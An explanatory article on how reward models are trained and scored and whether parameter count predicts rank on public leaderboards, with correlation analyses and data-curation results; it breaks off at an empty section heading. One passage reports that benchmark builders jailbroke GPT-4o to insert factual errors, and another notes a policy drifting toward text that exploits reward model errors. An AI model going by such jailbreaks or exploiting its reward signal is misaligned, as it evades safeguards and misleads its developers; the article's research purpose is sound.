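# Parameter count and performance on public reward model leaderboards

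## How reward models are trained and how leaderboards score them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to prompts. Developers train it on judgments about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to improve a language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT or Claude. Almost all reward models are converted language models, so they come in a similar range of sizes. Those on public leaderboards range from 400 million to 340 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

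The leaderboards rank reward models by how often they give the better answer the higher score. Models of 8 billion parameters or fewer often match or beat models of 27, 70 or even 340 billion, so size is only loosely related to rank, even though larger language models are usually more capable and one would expect larger reward models to be more accurate. The small models may have had better training data. Size may also help, with its effect hidden by the many other differences between the models. Or the tests may be unable to measure what size adds. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of where a reward model's scores come from and how each leaderboard turns them into a rank.

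### What a reward model is for

No one has a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe the usual sequence in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Annotators compare answers, developers train a copy of the language model to predict the comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the predictions to update the original model.

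The language model that undergoes this last step is the policy. In each round the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity that the algorithm tries to increase is typically

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

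where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the policy as it stood before training. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy can drift toward whatever odd text happens to score highest, since the reward model only approximates human judgment and the algorithm will find its errors along with its insights. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set β to 0.05 in their main runs.

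Best-of-N sampling needs no such training. The language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores all of them, and the user sees only the winner:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

The language model's parameters don't change, so the whole gain comes from choosing among its answers. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the high-scoring answers for a later round of training.

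In mathematics and code, a program can sometimes check the answer and supply the reward directly, instead of a learned reward model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that general conversation has no such checker and that training there still depends on a learned reward.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled as chosen (better) and the other as rejected. The labels come from hired annotators, users or, increasingly, a strong language model. One mixture that Malik and colleagues trained on, from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu project, contains about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled.

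To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that outputs one number. The new layer is tiny compared with the billions of parameters beneath it, so a reward model is practically the same size as its starting model.

Training then needs a rule that connects two scores to one label. The standard rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the modelled probability that a person prefers A is

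$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.50.

The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label in the data. For a chosen and a rejected answer it works out as

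$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}\big)$$

If the annotator chose A in the example, the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is log(1 + e¹), about 1.31. Training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks against the label therefore change its parameters most. This helps when the label is right, but when the label is wrong and the model had ranked the pair correctly, it gives the mislabeled pair an unusually large influence.

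The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of zero has no particular meaning, and a 7 from one reward model cannot be compared with a 7 from another. Malik and colleagues therefore had to convert scores to ranks before comparing how different reward models treated the same answers.

### Scalar, generative and implicit rewards

A model built this way, called a scalar reward model, reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number without writing any text. Other models use the same body but produce different outputs. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, describe multi-objective models, which output a separate number for each quality (correctness, readability, verbosity). Wang and colleagues discuss models that output a distribution of possible scores to represent disagreement among annotators.

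A generative reward model writes a judgment, often with reasoning, before it gives a score or names the better answer. Some developers train language models for this task. Others prompt an off-the-shelf chat model, which the literature then usually calls an LLM judge. Writing lets the model work through a proof or trace a program before it reaches a verdict. It also takes far more computation, because the model must generate the judgment word by word, while a scalar model makes a single pass over the answer.

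Reward models of yet another sort turn up on leaderboards almost by accident. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy straight on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. But a DPO-trained model contains an implicit reward, which anyone can read off by comparing its probabilities with those of the reference model it started from:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

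Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The comparison then depends on how much DPO training has changed each answer's log-probability. Suppose one answer has log-probability −45 under the reference model and −40 under the trained model, while another goes from −39 to −38. The first answer has the higher implicit reward because it gained 5 and the second gained 1, even though the trained model is still more likely to write the second. Scoring this way takes a pass through both models. Where the reference model is unavailable, Liu and colleagues set its probability to 1 and use the trained model's probabilities alone.

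### What parameter count measures and what it costs

The parameter count is the number of weights in the network. It roughly indicates how much a model can store and compute, but not how well training used that capacity. Some leaderboards include closed models, such as GPT-4o and the Claude models, that cannot be compared by size because their developers have not published parameter counts.

The memory a model needs is proportional to its parameter count. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, a model of 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes, one of 70 billion takes 140 and one of 340 billion takes 680. The A100 graphics processors that Malik and colleagues used hold at most 80 gigabytes each, so the 8-billion model fits on one and the 70-billion model has to be split over more than one.

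Larger models also take more time to evaluate and more GPU hours to train. Malik and colleagues report that their benchmark takes about 8 minutes to run for an average 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes for an average 70-billion one. The gap is wider in training, where each 8-billion reward model took 64 GPU hours per epoch (one pass through the training data) and each 70-billion one took 1,280 GPU hours. Malik and colleagues do not say how many epochs the second figure covers, so the per-epoch ratio is 20 if the large models trained for one epoch and 10 if they trained for two.

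A reward model is trained once but uses computing resources every time it scores an answer. In best-of-16, it scores sixteen answers for each one the user sees, and in policy training it scores every answer the policy generates. Malik and colleagues ran seventeen policy-training experiments, each of which used 16 GPUs for two days with a reward model running throughout. A small reward model that ranks answers as well as a large one would save memory and time in both uses, so a tie between the two on a leaderboard matters in practice. Leaderboards rank models by accuracy and don't account for the computing resources they use.

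### How the benchmarks are built and scored

Before 2024, developers mostly tested a reward model on pairs held out from existing preference datasets. Annotators disagree on such pairs so often that accuracy has a ceiling between 60 and 70%, according to Lambert and colleagues. The benchmarks behind the public leaderboards try to avoid this problem, mostly by using pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that can be checked.

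| Benchmark | Released | Test items | Score expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | March 2024 | 2,985 preference pairs | 50% |
| RM-Bench | October 2024 | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | 50% |
| RMB | October 2024 | over 18,000 pairs, plus lists of answers | 50% on pairs, a third or less on lists |
| PPE | October 2024 | 16,038 pairs, plus 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | 50% on pairs |
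| JudgeBench | October 2024 | 350 pairs | 50% for a scalar model |
| RewardBench 2 | June 2025 | 1,865 prompts, most with four answers | 25%, except on Ties |

All leaderboards score preference pairs the same way. The reward model scores both answers and gets a point if the chosen answer scores higher. The margin does not matter, so a pair scored 2.0 and 1.0 counts the same as one scored 2.0 and 1.99.

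Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench largely from existing evaluation sets and divided it into four sections. Chat (358 pairs) has clearly better answers paired with clearly worse ones, such as an answer by GPT-4 Turbo with one by Alpaca, a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters. Chat Hard (456 pairs) adds answers of nearly equal quality and trick pairs, in which the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different prompt. Safety (740 pairs) covers requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer because they are harmless, despite containing alarming words. Reasoning (1,431 pairs) has 447 math problems, each with a reference solution and a wrong one, and 984 programming tasks, each with working code and code that contains a bug.

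A fifth section, Prior Sets, contains about 17,200 pairs from the older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of each other section in the final score because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined.

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to address a problem with pairs like those in the Chat section. If a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a weak one the rejected answer, a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o therefore wrote both answers. For the 129 chat prompts, the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to misbehave, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. In one pair, the only difference is that the wrong answer has Schrödinger's cat illustrating quantum entanglement instead of quantum superposition. For the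 529 mathematics and 228 code prompts, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong solution, using reference answers and unit tests to tell them apart. The 441 safety prompts are a partial exception because GPT-4o would not write the harmful answers, so an uncensored Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote those.

Each answer then appears in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each chosen (better) version with each rejected (worse) version gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 in all. Both answers have the same style in the three Normal comparisons. The chosen answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, and the rejected answer has it in the three Hard ones. In the chat domain, chosen answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in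 the concise style and 423 in the Markdown style. A reward model that has learned to favour long, well-formatted text will do well on Easy and badly on Hard, and the average of the nine comparisons combines these results.

Malik and colleagues, much the same team that made RewardBench, published RewardBench 2 at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. A prompt usually comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, rather than a pair of answers, and the reward model earns the point only if it scores the right answer above all three, so guessing yields 25%. A reward model that scores the right answer above any single wrong one 80% of the time would, if its errors were independent, score it above all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Errors are not really independent, so the true figure would be somewhat higher, but scores on RewardBench 2 and RewardBench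 are still not comparable.

Most of the prompts are ones that real users typed and that earlier evaluations had not used. The answers come from 20 different models and, in places, from people. The six domains are:

- Factuality (475 prompts), where the wrong answers contain factual errors, some natural and some induced by instruction;
- Precise Instruction Following (160), where the prompt carries a constraint such as avoiding the letter u, and a small program checks each answer against it;
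- Math (183), with problems from middle-school geometry to college chemistry and calculus, every one of which the researchers verified by hand;
- Safety (450), with one proper refusal, full or partial, against three answers that comply;
- Focus (495), the successor to Chat Hard, where the wrong answers respond to a subtly altered prompt;
- Ties (102), where several answers are equally right.

Prompts in Ties have several right answers, so they need their own scoring rule. Asked for a colour of the rainbow, a model may correctly say red or green, and a good reward model should score both above brown, with little difference between them. Malik and colleagues combine two checks: whether every right answer scores above every wrong answer, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown pass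 both, with a gap of 1.6 and a spread of 0.4. Scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 1.0 pass the first check but fail the second, because the gap is only 0.2 and the spread is 1.8.

Malik and colleagues test each generative reward model in two ways. In the first, the model is given all four answers and prompted to pick the best. In the second, it rates each answer separately from 1 to 10. These ratings are often tied. If the right answer ties for first place, the model earns half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. The leaderboard shows each model's higher score from the two methods.

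The other three benchmarks matter mainly as cross-checks. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) from votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena on pairs of answers, and from sets of 32 answers by one model to a question with a checkable solution. Papers generally report a preference score for the first and a correctness score for the second.

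*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 kinds of real user request, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. GPT-4 graded the answers. Some test items are pairs of answers, and others are lists in which the reward model must rank the best answer above all the others. RMB has 25,845 test items in total, according to *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason in text.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct GPT-4o answer with an incorrect one on hard questions in general knowledge (154 pairs), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). An LLM judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order doesn't affect its result.

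Most of these leaderboards rank models by an average over domains, with weights chosen by the benchmark's designers. RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, regardless of size. A six-point gain on Ties, or about six prompts, therefore raises the overall score by one point, as does a six-point gain on Focus, or about thirty prompts. RewardBench weights most of its sections internally by number of pairs but counts mathematics and code equally within Reasoning, so one Chat pair has about five and a half times the influence of one programming pair on the final score. When domains have equal weight, a model that scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in safety gets the same average as one with the scores reversed, so two reward models with the same overall score can have quite different strengths. A large model's advantage in one domain can also be cancelled out by a small model's lead in another.

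## What the published scores show about size

### The rankings in 2024

Large models led the first public reward model leaderboard when it opened. *RewardBench* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's launch announcement from March of that year, ranks Starling-RM-34B, with 34 billion parameters, first and a Tülu 2 model with 70 billion second among just over 30 models tested. Two versions of Mixtral, with about 47 billion parameters each, came third and fifth. The fourth-place model had only 7 billion.

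By June, Lambert and colleagues had tested more than 80 models, and the four best now had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Starling-RM-34B was fifth and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 was tenth. The new leader, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0, about 13 points more than Tülu 2, and 11 of the top 20 had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Lambert and colleagues still called scale "a crucial property", pointing to the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models. They noticed that only large models and models trained from Llama 3 did well on the Chat Hard and Reasoning sections. The three best models all started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta had released in April, so a newer starting model seems to have made up for much of the difference in size.

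Later that month a far larger model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, took first place. *RewardBench (Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling)* (Walker, 2024), a page on a software vendor's site, has a copy of the leaderboard from 28 June, with Nemotron at 92.2 and ArmoRM second at 90.8. ArmoRM's score is higher than the 89.0 in the paper because it is the plain average of the four main sections, without Prior Sets. Nemotron has more than 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM and leads by 1.4 points. Its lead comes entirely from Chat Hard, where it scored 87.1 to ArmoRM's 76.8. ArmoRM was slightly ahead on Chat and Reasoning, and the two tied on Safety.

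The 340-billion model had no such lead on other tests. On the correctness half of PPE, Frick and colleagues measured how reliably each reward model scored right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over separate tests on answers from four language models, the 340-billion model and the 7-billion InternLM2-7B-Reward both got 0.61. A 27-billion model from Skywork got 0.55, no better than a 1.8-billion one.

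### Twenty-four models on seven benchmarks

Pairs like these are easy to pick to suit either side, so a fairer test uses many models that one team has scored on many benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), also from Skywork, has the largest such table. It evaluates 24 earlier open reward models, from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and the two halves of PPE, and averages the seven scores. A few of the models predict a spread of possible scores, but all of them end up with one number per answer. The table doesn't list size, but nearly all the model names include it, so readers can calculate how size and score are related.

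The calculation uses the logarithm of size, so doubling from 2 to 4 billion parameters counts the same as doubling from 35 to 70 billion. Log size is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count in billions, which is 1 for a model of 10 billion parameters and 2 for a model of 100 billion. The 24 log sizes average 1.05, which corresponds to about 11 billion parameters, and the 24 scores average 67.7.

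| Parameters (billions) | Models | Log size, relative to the average | Mean score | Score, relative to the average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | −0.80 | 58.8 | −8.9 | +7.1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.75 | 66.3 | −1.4 | +1.1 |
| 7 | 4 | −0.21 | 65.0 | −2.7 | +2.2 |
| 8 | 10 | −0.15 | 68.6 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| 20 | 1 | +0.25 | 67.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 27 | 4 | +0.38 | 69.4 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| 34 | 1 | +0.48 | 64.2 | −3.5 | −1.7 |
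| 70 | 2 | +0.79 | 72.7 | +5.0 | +7.9 |

Mean scores rise with size, but unevenly. The 70-billion-parameter models average about 4 points higher than the 8-billion ones, while the 27-billion models average less than 1 point higher. The one 34-billion model scored lower than every model but the smallest.

The Pearson correlation coefficient summarises the pattern in one number between −1 and 1. With x for log size and y for score, it is

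$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is positive when larger models tend to score above average and smaller ones below. Each row of the table contributes the number of models times the two relative figures. For the 70-billion models this is 2 × 0.79 × 5.0, or 7.9. The eight contributions add up to 17.8. The bottom of the fraction measures how widely the sizes and scores vary. The squared deviations sum to 3.72 for log size and 231.7 for score, so

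$$r = \frac{17.8}{\sqrt{3.72 \times 231.7}} = \frac{17.8}{29.3} \approx 0.61$$

With a correlation of 0.61, differences in size account for about 37% of the variance in the scores (0.61 squared). The best-fitting straight line rises by 4.8 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, or 1.4 points per doubling.

The same calculation gives a weaker correlation on every single benchmark:

| Benchmark | Correlation of score with log size, 24 models |
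|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.55 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.51 |
| RewardBench | 0.47 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.43 |
| RM-Bench | 0.37 |
| PPE, preference | 0.31 |
| RMB | 0.26 |
| Average of the seven | 0.61 |

Averaging probably helps because each benchmark has its own noise and quirks, which partly cancel out. In an extreme case, QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for the highest score of the 24 models on RewardBench 2 (76.7) but gets 52.3 on the preference half of PPE, barely better than guessing. If size and score were unrelated, 24 independent models would still show a correlation stronger than 0.40 in either direction about one time in twenty. The correlations for RM-Bench, RMB and PPE preference are weaker than that, so none of those three benchmarks shows a clear size effect by itself.

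The correlation of 0.61 also depends heavily on three models, one with 1.8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion, which contribute 15.0 of the 17.8 in its numerator. Removing the 1.8-billion model lowers the correlation to 0.49, removing the two 70-billion models lowers it to 0.45, and removing all three lowers it to 0.21, even though the remaining 21 models still range from 2 to 34 billion parameters.

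Size cannot explain the difference between the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models either. The fitted line predicts a gain of about 0.3 points, but the group means differ by 3.5. All ten 8-billion models started from Llama 3 or 3.1, whereas the 7-billion models started from other families, including Mistral, Qwen2 and InternLM2. The difference probably comes from the starting models, the preference data or both.

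### Adding the Skywork-Reward-V2 models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues compiled the table to compare existing models with eight of their own, the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on a much larger and more heavily curated set of preference pairs. The smallest averages 70.9, higher than any of the ten earlier 8-billion models. The 1.7-billion model averages 75.2, higher than the better of the two 70-billion models (73.8), but scores lower than that model on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The two best in the series, both with 8 billion parameters, average 85.8 and 88.6.

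Among these eight models, the correlation between size and score is 0.89. Among the 24 earlier models it is 0.61, but across all 32 models it is −0.03.

The sum in the numerator shows how this happens. When two groups are pooled, it splits into three parts: the sum within the first group, the sum within the second, and a part that depends only on how the two group averages differ. The first two are 17.8 and 16.7, both positive. For the third, the earlier models have an average log size of 1.05 and an average score of 67.7, while the V2 models have an average log size of 0.47 (about 3 billion parameters) and an average score of 78.4. The V2 group is smaller in size by 0.58 and higher in score by 10.7, so the third part is negative. With 24 models in one group and 8 in the other, the weight is 24 × 8 / 32, or 6:

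$$17.8 + 16.7 - (6 \times 0.576 \times 10.66) = 34.5 - 36.8 \approx -2.3$$

The difference between the groups almost exactly cancels the trend within them. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each of several groups can vanish or reverse when the groups are combined. It arises when a third factor affects the outcome and is unevenly distributed. Here, the models with the highest scores for their size come from one developer and are all small. When each model is compared only with its own group's average, the correlation between size and score across all 32 models is 0.69.

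Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the V2 models small because of training cost and the difficulty of deploying larger ones, though they accept that starting from models of around 70 billion parameters would give greater gains. If they had trained one and it had done better than their 8-billion-parameter models, the pooled correlation would have been positive instead of −0.03. The correlation therefore depends on which models people happened to build and publish, and developers can't use it to predict how the same reward model would perform if trained at a larger size.

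However, the split into two groups is a choice, and the 0.61 correlation still pools 24 earlier models from many developers with different data. The uneven spread of data and starting models could be inflating the correlation or hiding part of a stronger effect.

### How much weight the correlations can bear

Twenty-four models is a small sample. If the models were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.61 would run from about 0.27 to 0.81, or from a weak relationship to a strong one.

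The 24 models are not independent, since 17 of them started from Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. All four 27-billion-parameter models started from Gemma 2 and both 70-billion-parameter models from Llama 3.1, so comparing those two sizes also compares two model families. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same starting model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

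A reward model's scores depend partly on the pretrained model it started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading models from RewardBench, all built on Llama or Gemma. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model that the same developer had trained on the same preference data gave them to variants of "Freedom". The choice of starting model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how differently the ten models ranked words. Two reward models with the same starting model will therefore tend to make some of the same mistakes, and they add less information to a correlation between size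 and score than two unrelated models would.

The sizes are also clustered, with 14 of the 24 models at 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the slope depends heavily on the few that are smaller or larger. The largest model in the table has 70 billion parameters, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues also report an RM-Bench score of 69.5 for the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Adding it would lower the RM-Bench correlation from 0.37 to 0.29.

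The scores are also uncertain. ArmoRM gets 59.7 on JudgeBench in the Skywork table but 53.2 in the one that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026. That 6.5-point gap is larger than the 4-point gap between the average 8-billion-parameter model and the average 70-billion-parameter one. ArmoRM's averages over the six scores that both tables include are closer, at 63.5 and 62.3, which is another reason to trust the seven-benchmark average more than the score on any single benchmark.

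*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) seems to be the closest published analysis of predictors other than size. It compares a reward model's performance with its starting model's scores on standard capability benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks correlate with reward model performance at 0.8 or more, a stronger relationship than size shows in any column of the Skywork table for the earlier models. This correlation fits the jump in June 2024, when 8-billion-parameter models built on Llama 3 passed a 70-billion-parameter model built on the older Llama 2. Part of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from the starting model's ability, and newer small models can be capable too.

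### The leaderboards in 2026

RewardBench no longer separates the best models well. Stanford AIMS Lab's database of benchmark results lists it as saturated, with 118 models (*RewardBench* page), and lists RewardBench 2, with 188 models, as not saturated.

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Malik and colleagues list the top 21 models on RewardBench 2. First place goes to the 8-billion Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1, with 84.1. Next come two generative reward models of 72 and 70 billion parameters, with 82.1 and 80.5, both from a project called LMUnit. Eight of the 21 have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and eight have 27 billion or more:

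| Size | Places in the top 21 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion or fewer | 1, 6, 13, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 75.8 |
| 27 billion or more | 2, 3, 8, 9, 11, 12, 15, 21 | 76.9 |
| Not public, or not in the model's name | 4, 5, 7, 10, 14 | 77.8 |

The mean scores of the small and large models differ by about one point, but a list of top models will understate any difference because it leaves out the models of either size that did badly. The four highest-ranked small models, in places 1, 6, 13 and 16, are all from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Without them, the best small model would rank thirteenth of the remaining 17. One developer's models therefore account for the strong showing of small models near the top of RewardBench 2, and they also bring the pooled correlation down to zero.

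The pattern is similar on the other benchmarks. On Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, a mid-2026 list of reported results, another 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model is first on RewardBench (97.8), RM-Bench (96.0), RMB (89.3) and the preference half of PPE (79.8). OpenRS is first on JudgeBench (93.3). Such lists collect results from many sources, so they are less reliable than a table one team produced under one protocol.

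In the September 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, which averages six of the seven scores, an 8-billion-parameter V2 model built on Qwen3 ranks first with 76.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows with 68.5, then a 70-billion NVIDIA model with 67.8. The two new 8-billion models that Wang and colleagues trained score 66.2 and 65.8, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B comes last with 60.1. Outside the V2 series, 8-billion reward models still score a little below the best larger ones, roughly as they did in 2024.

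Both rankings provide little evidence about the largest language models now in use. The closed models in RewardBench 2, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are from 2025, and the two in Wang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from 2024.

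## The view that data curation explains the results

The Skywork team credits training data for the performance of its Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the highest-ranked small models on the leaderboards. The team argues that earlier reward models fell short mainly because public preference data was narrow, labelled by language models or poorly checked, and that a small model trained on better data can outperform a much larger one. The argument goes back to a far smaller dataset that the team assembled in 2024.

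### The 80,000 selected pairs

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) selected 81,973 preference pairs from about 378,000 in seven public datasets. Four of the datasets, all called Magpie, supplied 93% of the original pairs. In Magpie, Llama models write both the questions and the answers. ArmoRM, the 8-billion-parameter reward model that led RewardBench in June 2024, then scores five answers to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected ones.

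The researchers averaged the two ArmoRM scores for each Magpie pair, then kept the top 30% of mathematics pairs, 30% of code pairs and 10% of everything else. ArmoRM often scored answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama above answers by 70-billion-parameter ones. The researchers attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the smaller model's pairs. They kept only 42 of that model's roughly 98,000 pairs. They say the adjustment worked but that they did not look for the best value.

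The safety pairs came from the WildGuardMix dataset. An early version of the reward model already ranked the ordinary safety pairs correctly, so the researchers dropped them and kept only pairs with adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look harmful. Training on all the adversarial pairs made the model worse at judging ordinary answers, so the researchers kept only the pairs that the previous version had ranked correctly. This rule limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also discards the difficult pairs with correct labels.

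The remaining two sources, HelpSteer2 and OffsetBias, were small. HelpSteer2 has human ratings, and in OffsetBias the rejected answer reads well but contains a specific error.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion and a 27-billion model on the selected pairs, on the full pool of 378,000, and on an older public mixture of about 700,000 pairs. The RewardBench scores were:

| Training data | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 27 billion |
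|---|---|---|
| Older mixture, 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Full pool, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Selected pairs, about 80,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Switching from the older mixture to the selected pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 5.6 points and the 27-billion-parameter model's by 5.7. Going from 8 to 27 billion parameters on the same data added 0.8 to 1.3 points. The 8-billion model trained on the selected pairs beat the 27-billion model trained on the older mixture by 4.4 points, even though it had less than a third of the parameters and about a ninth of the data.

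Most of that gain came from the change of sources. Selecting 80,000 of the 378,000 pairs added only 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. The new sources helped most on Chat Hard, the RewardBench section with trick pairs, where the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 67.3 to 84.5 with the full pool. The pairs in OffsetBias have much the same design as those trick pairs, so they probably contributed to the rise.

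Changing the loss function helped less than changing the data. The researchers trained the 27-billion-parameter model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and with seven alternatives, most of which push the scores of the two responses in a pair further apart or give more weight to difficult pairs. The model scored 93.8 with the standard loss and between 87.6 and 93.7 with the alternatives.

All these results are RewardBench scores, and the advantage of the 80,000 pairs largely disappears outside the RewardBench family. FsfairX is an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3 and trained on the 700,000-pair mixture. In the V2 paper's table of seven benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on a cleaned version of the selected pairs beats FsfairX by 8.4 points on RewardBench and 8.9 on RewardBench 2, but scores 1.2 points lower on average on the other five. The 2024 result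 is therefore good evidence that the choice of data can matter more than model size on that family of benchmarks, but weak evidence about reward models in general.

After publishing the models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues filtered the data again with several language models and by hand. Training on a set of 66,000 pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score to 94.9, and adding another 20,000 pairs raised it to 95.5. They did not release these versions, partly because they could not tell whether the higher scores reflected better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

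### Overlap with RewardBench

While the researchers were writing the paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in one of the Magpie datasets might also appear in the benchmark. The team suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which generated the dataset, had been trained on those prompts and reproduced them.

The researchers removed 4,957 overlapping pairs and retrained. Scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion one, whereas removing real contamination should normally lower them. The older 700,000-pair mixture had 15,349 matching prompts, against 5,402 in the original Skywork set, yet the models trained on it scored lower. Overlapping prompts therefore cannot explain the advantage of the 80,000 pairs on RewardBench, though the selection may still have favoured pairs that resemble the benchmark's.

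### An independent test of the same pairs

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), a later paper from an outside group, describes a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained on the cleaned set, starting from Gemma 2. The model averaged 66.9 on RM-Bench over five runs, close to the 67.6 of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the same data and started from a model in the same family.

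The 9-billion-parameter model has a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. It scored 87.6 on the Easy comparisons but 42.4, worse than guessing, on the Hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The model had learned from the selected pairs to prefer long, well-formatted answers.

The researchers then tried to correct the bias without adding or removing any pairs. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. To do this, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and checked whether the versions that fitted a given pair better also did better on each group of comparisons. They used these estimates to calculate a weight for every pair that should improve Hard at the expense of Easy, and retrained the model on the reweighted data.

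The Hard score rose by 14.2 points to 56.6, the Easy score fell by 14.0 to 73.6, and the overall score barely changed, from 66.9 to 66.4. The weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. So the balance of the training pairs strongly affected how much style influenced the scores at several model sizes. But Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench itself to set the weights, so part of the gain may be specific to that test. Rebalancing the 80,000 pairs also left the overall score about 26 points below the 92.8 that an 8-billion-parameter V2 model reached, so the V2 data must contribute something these pairs lack.

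### How the V2 pipeline works

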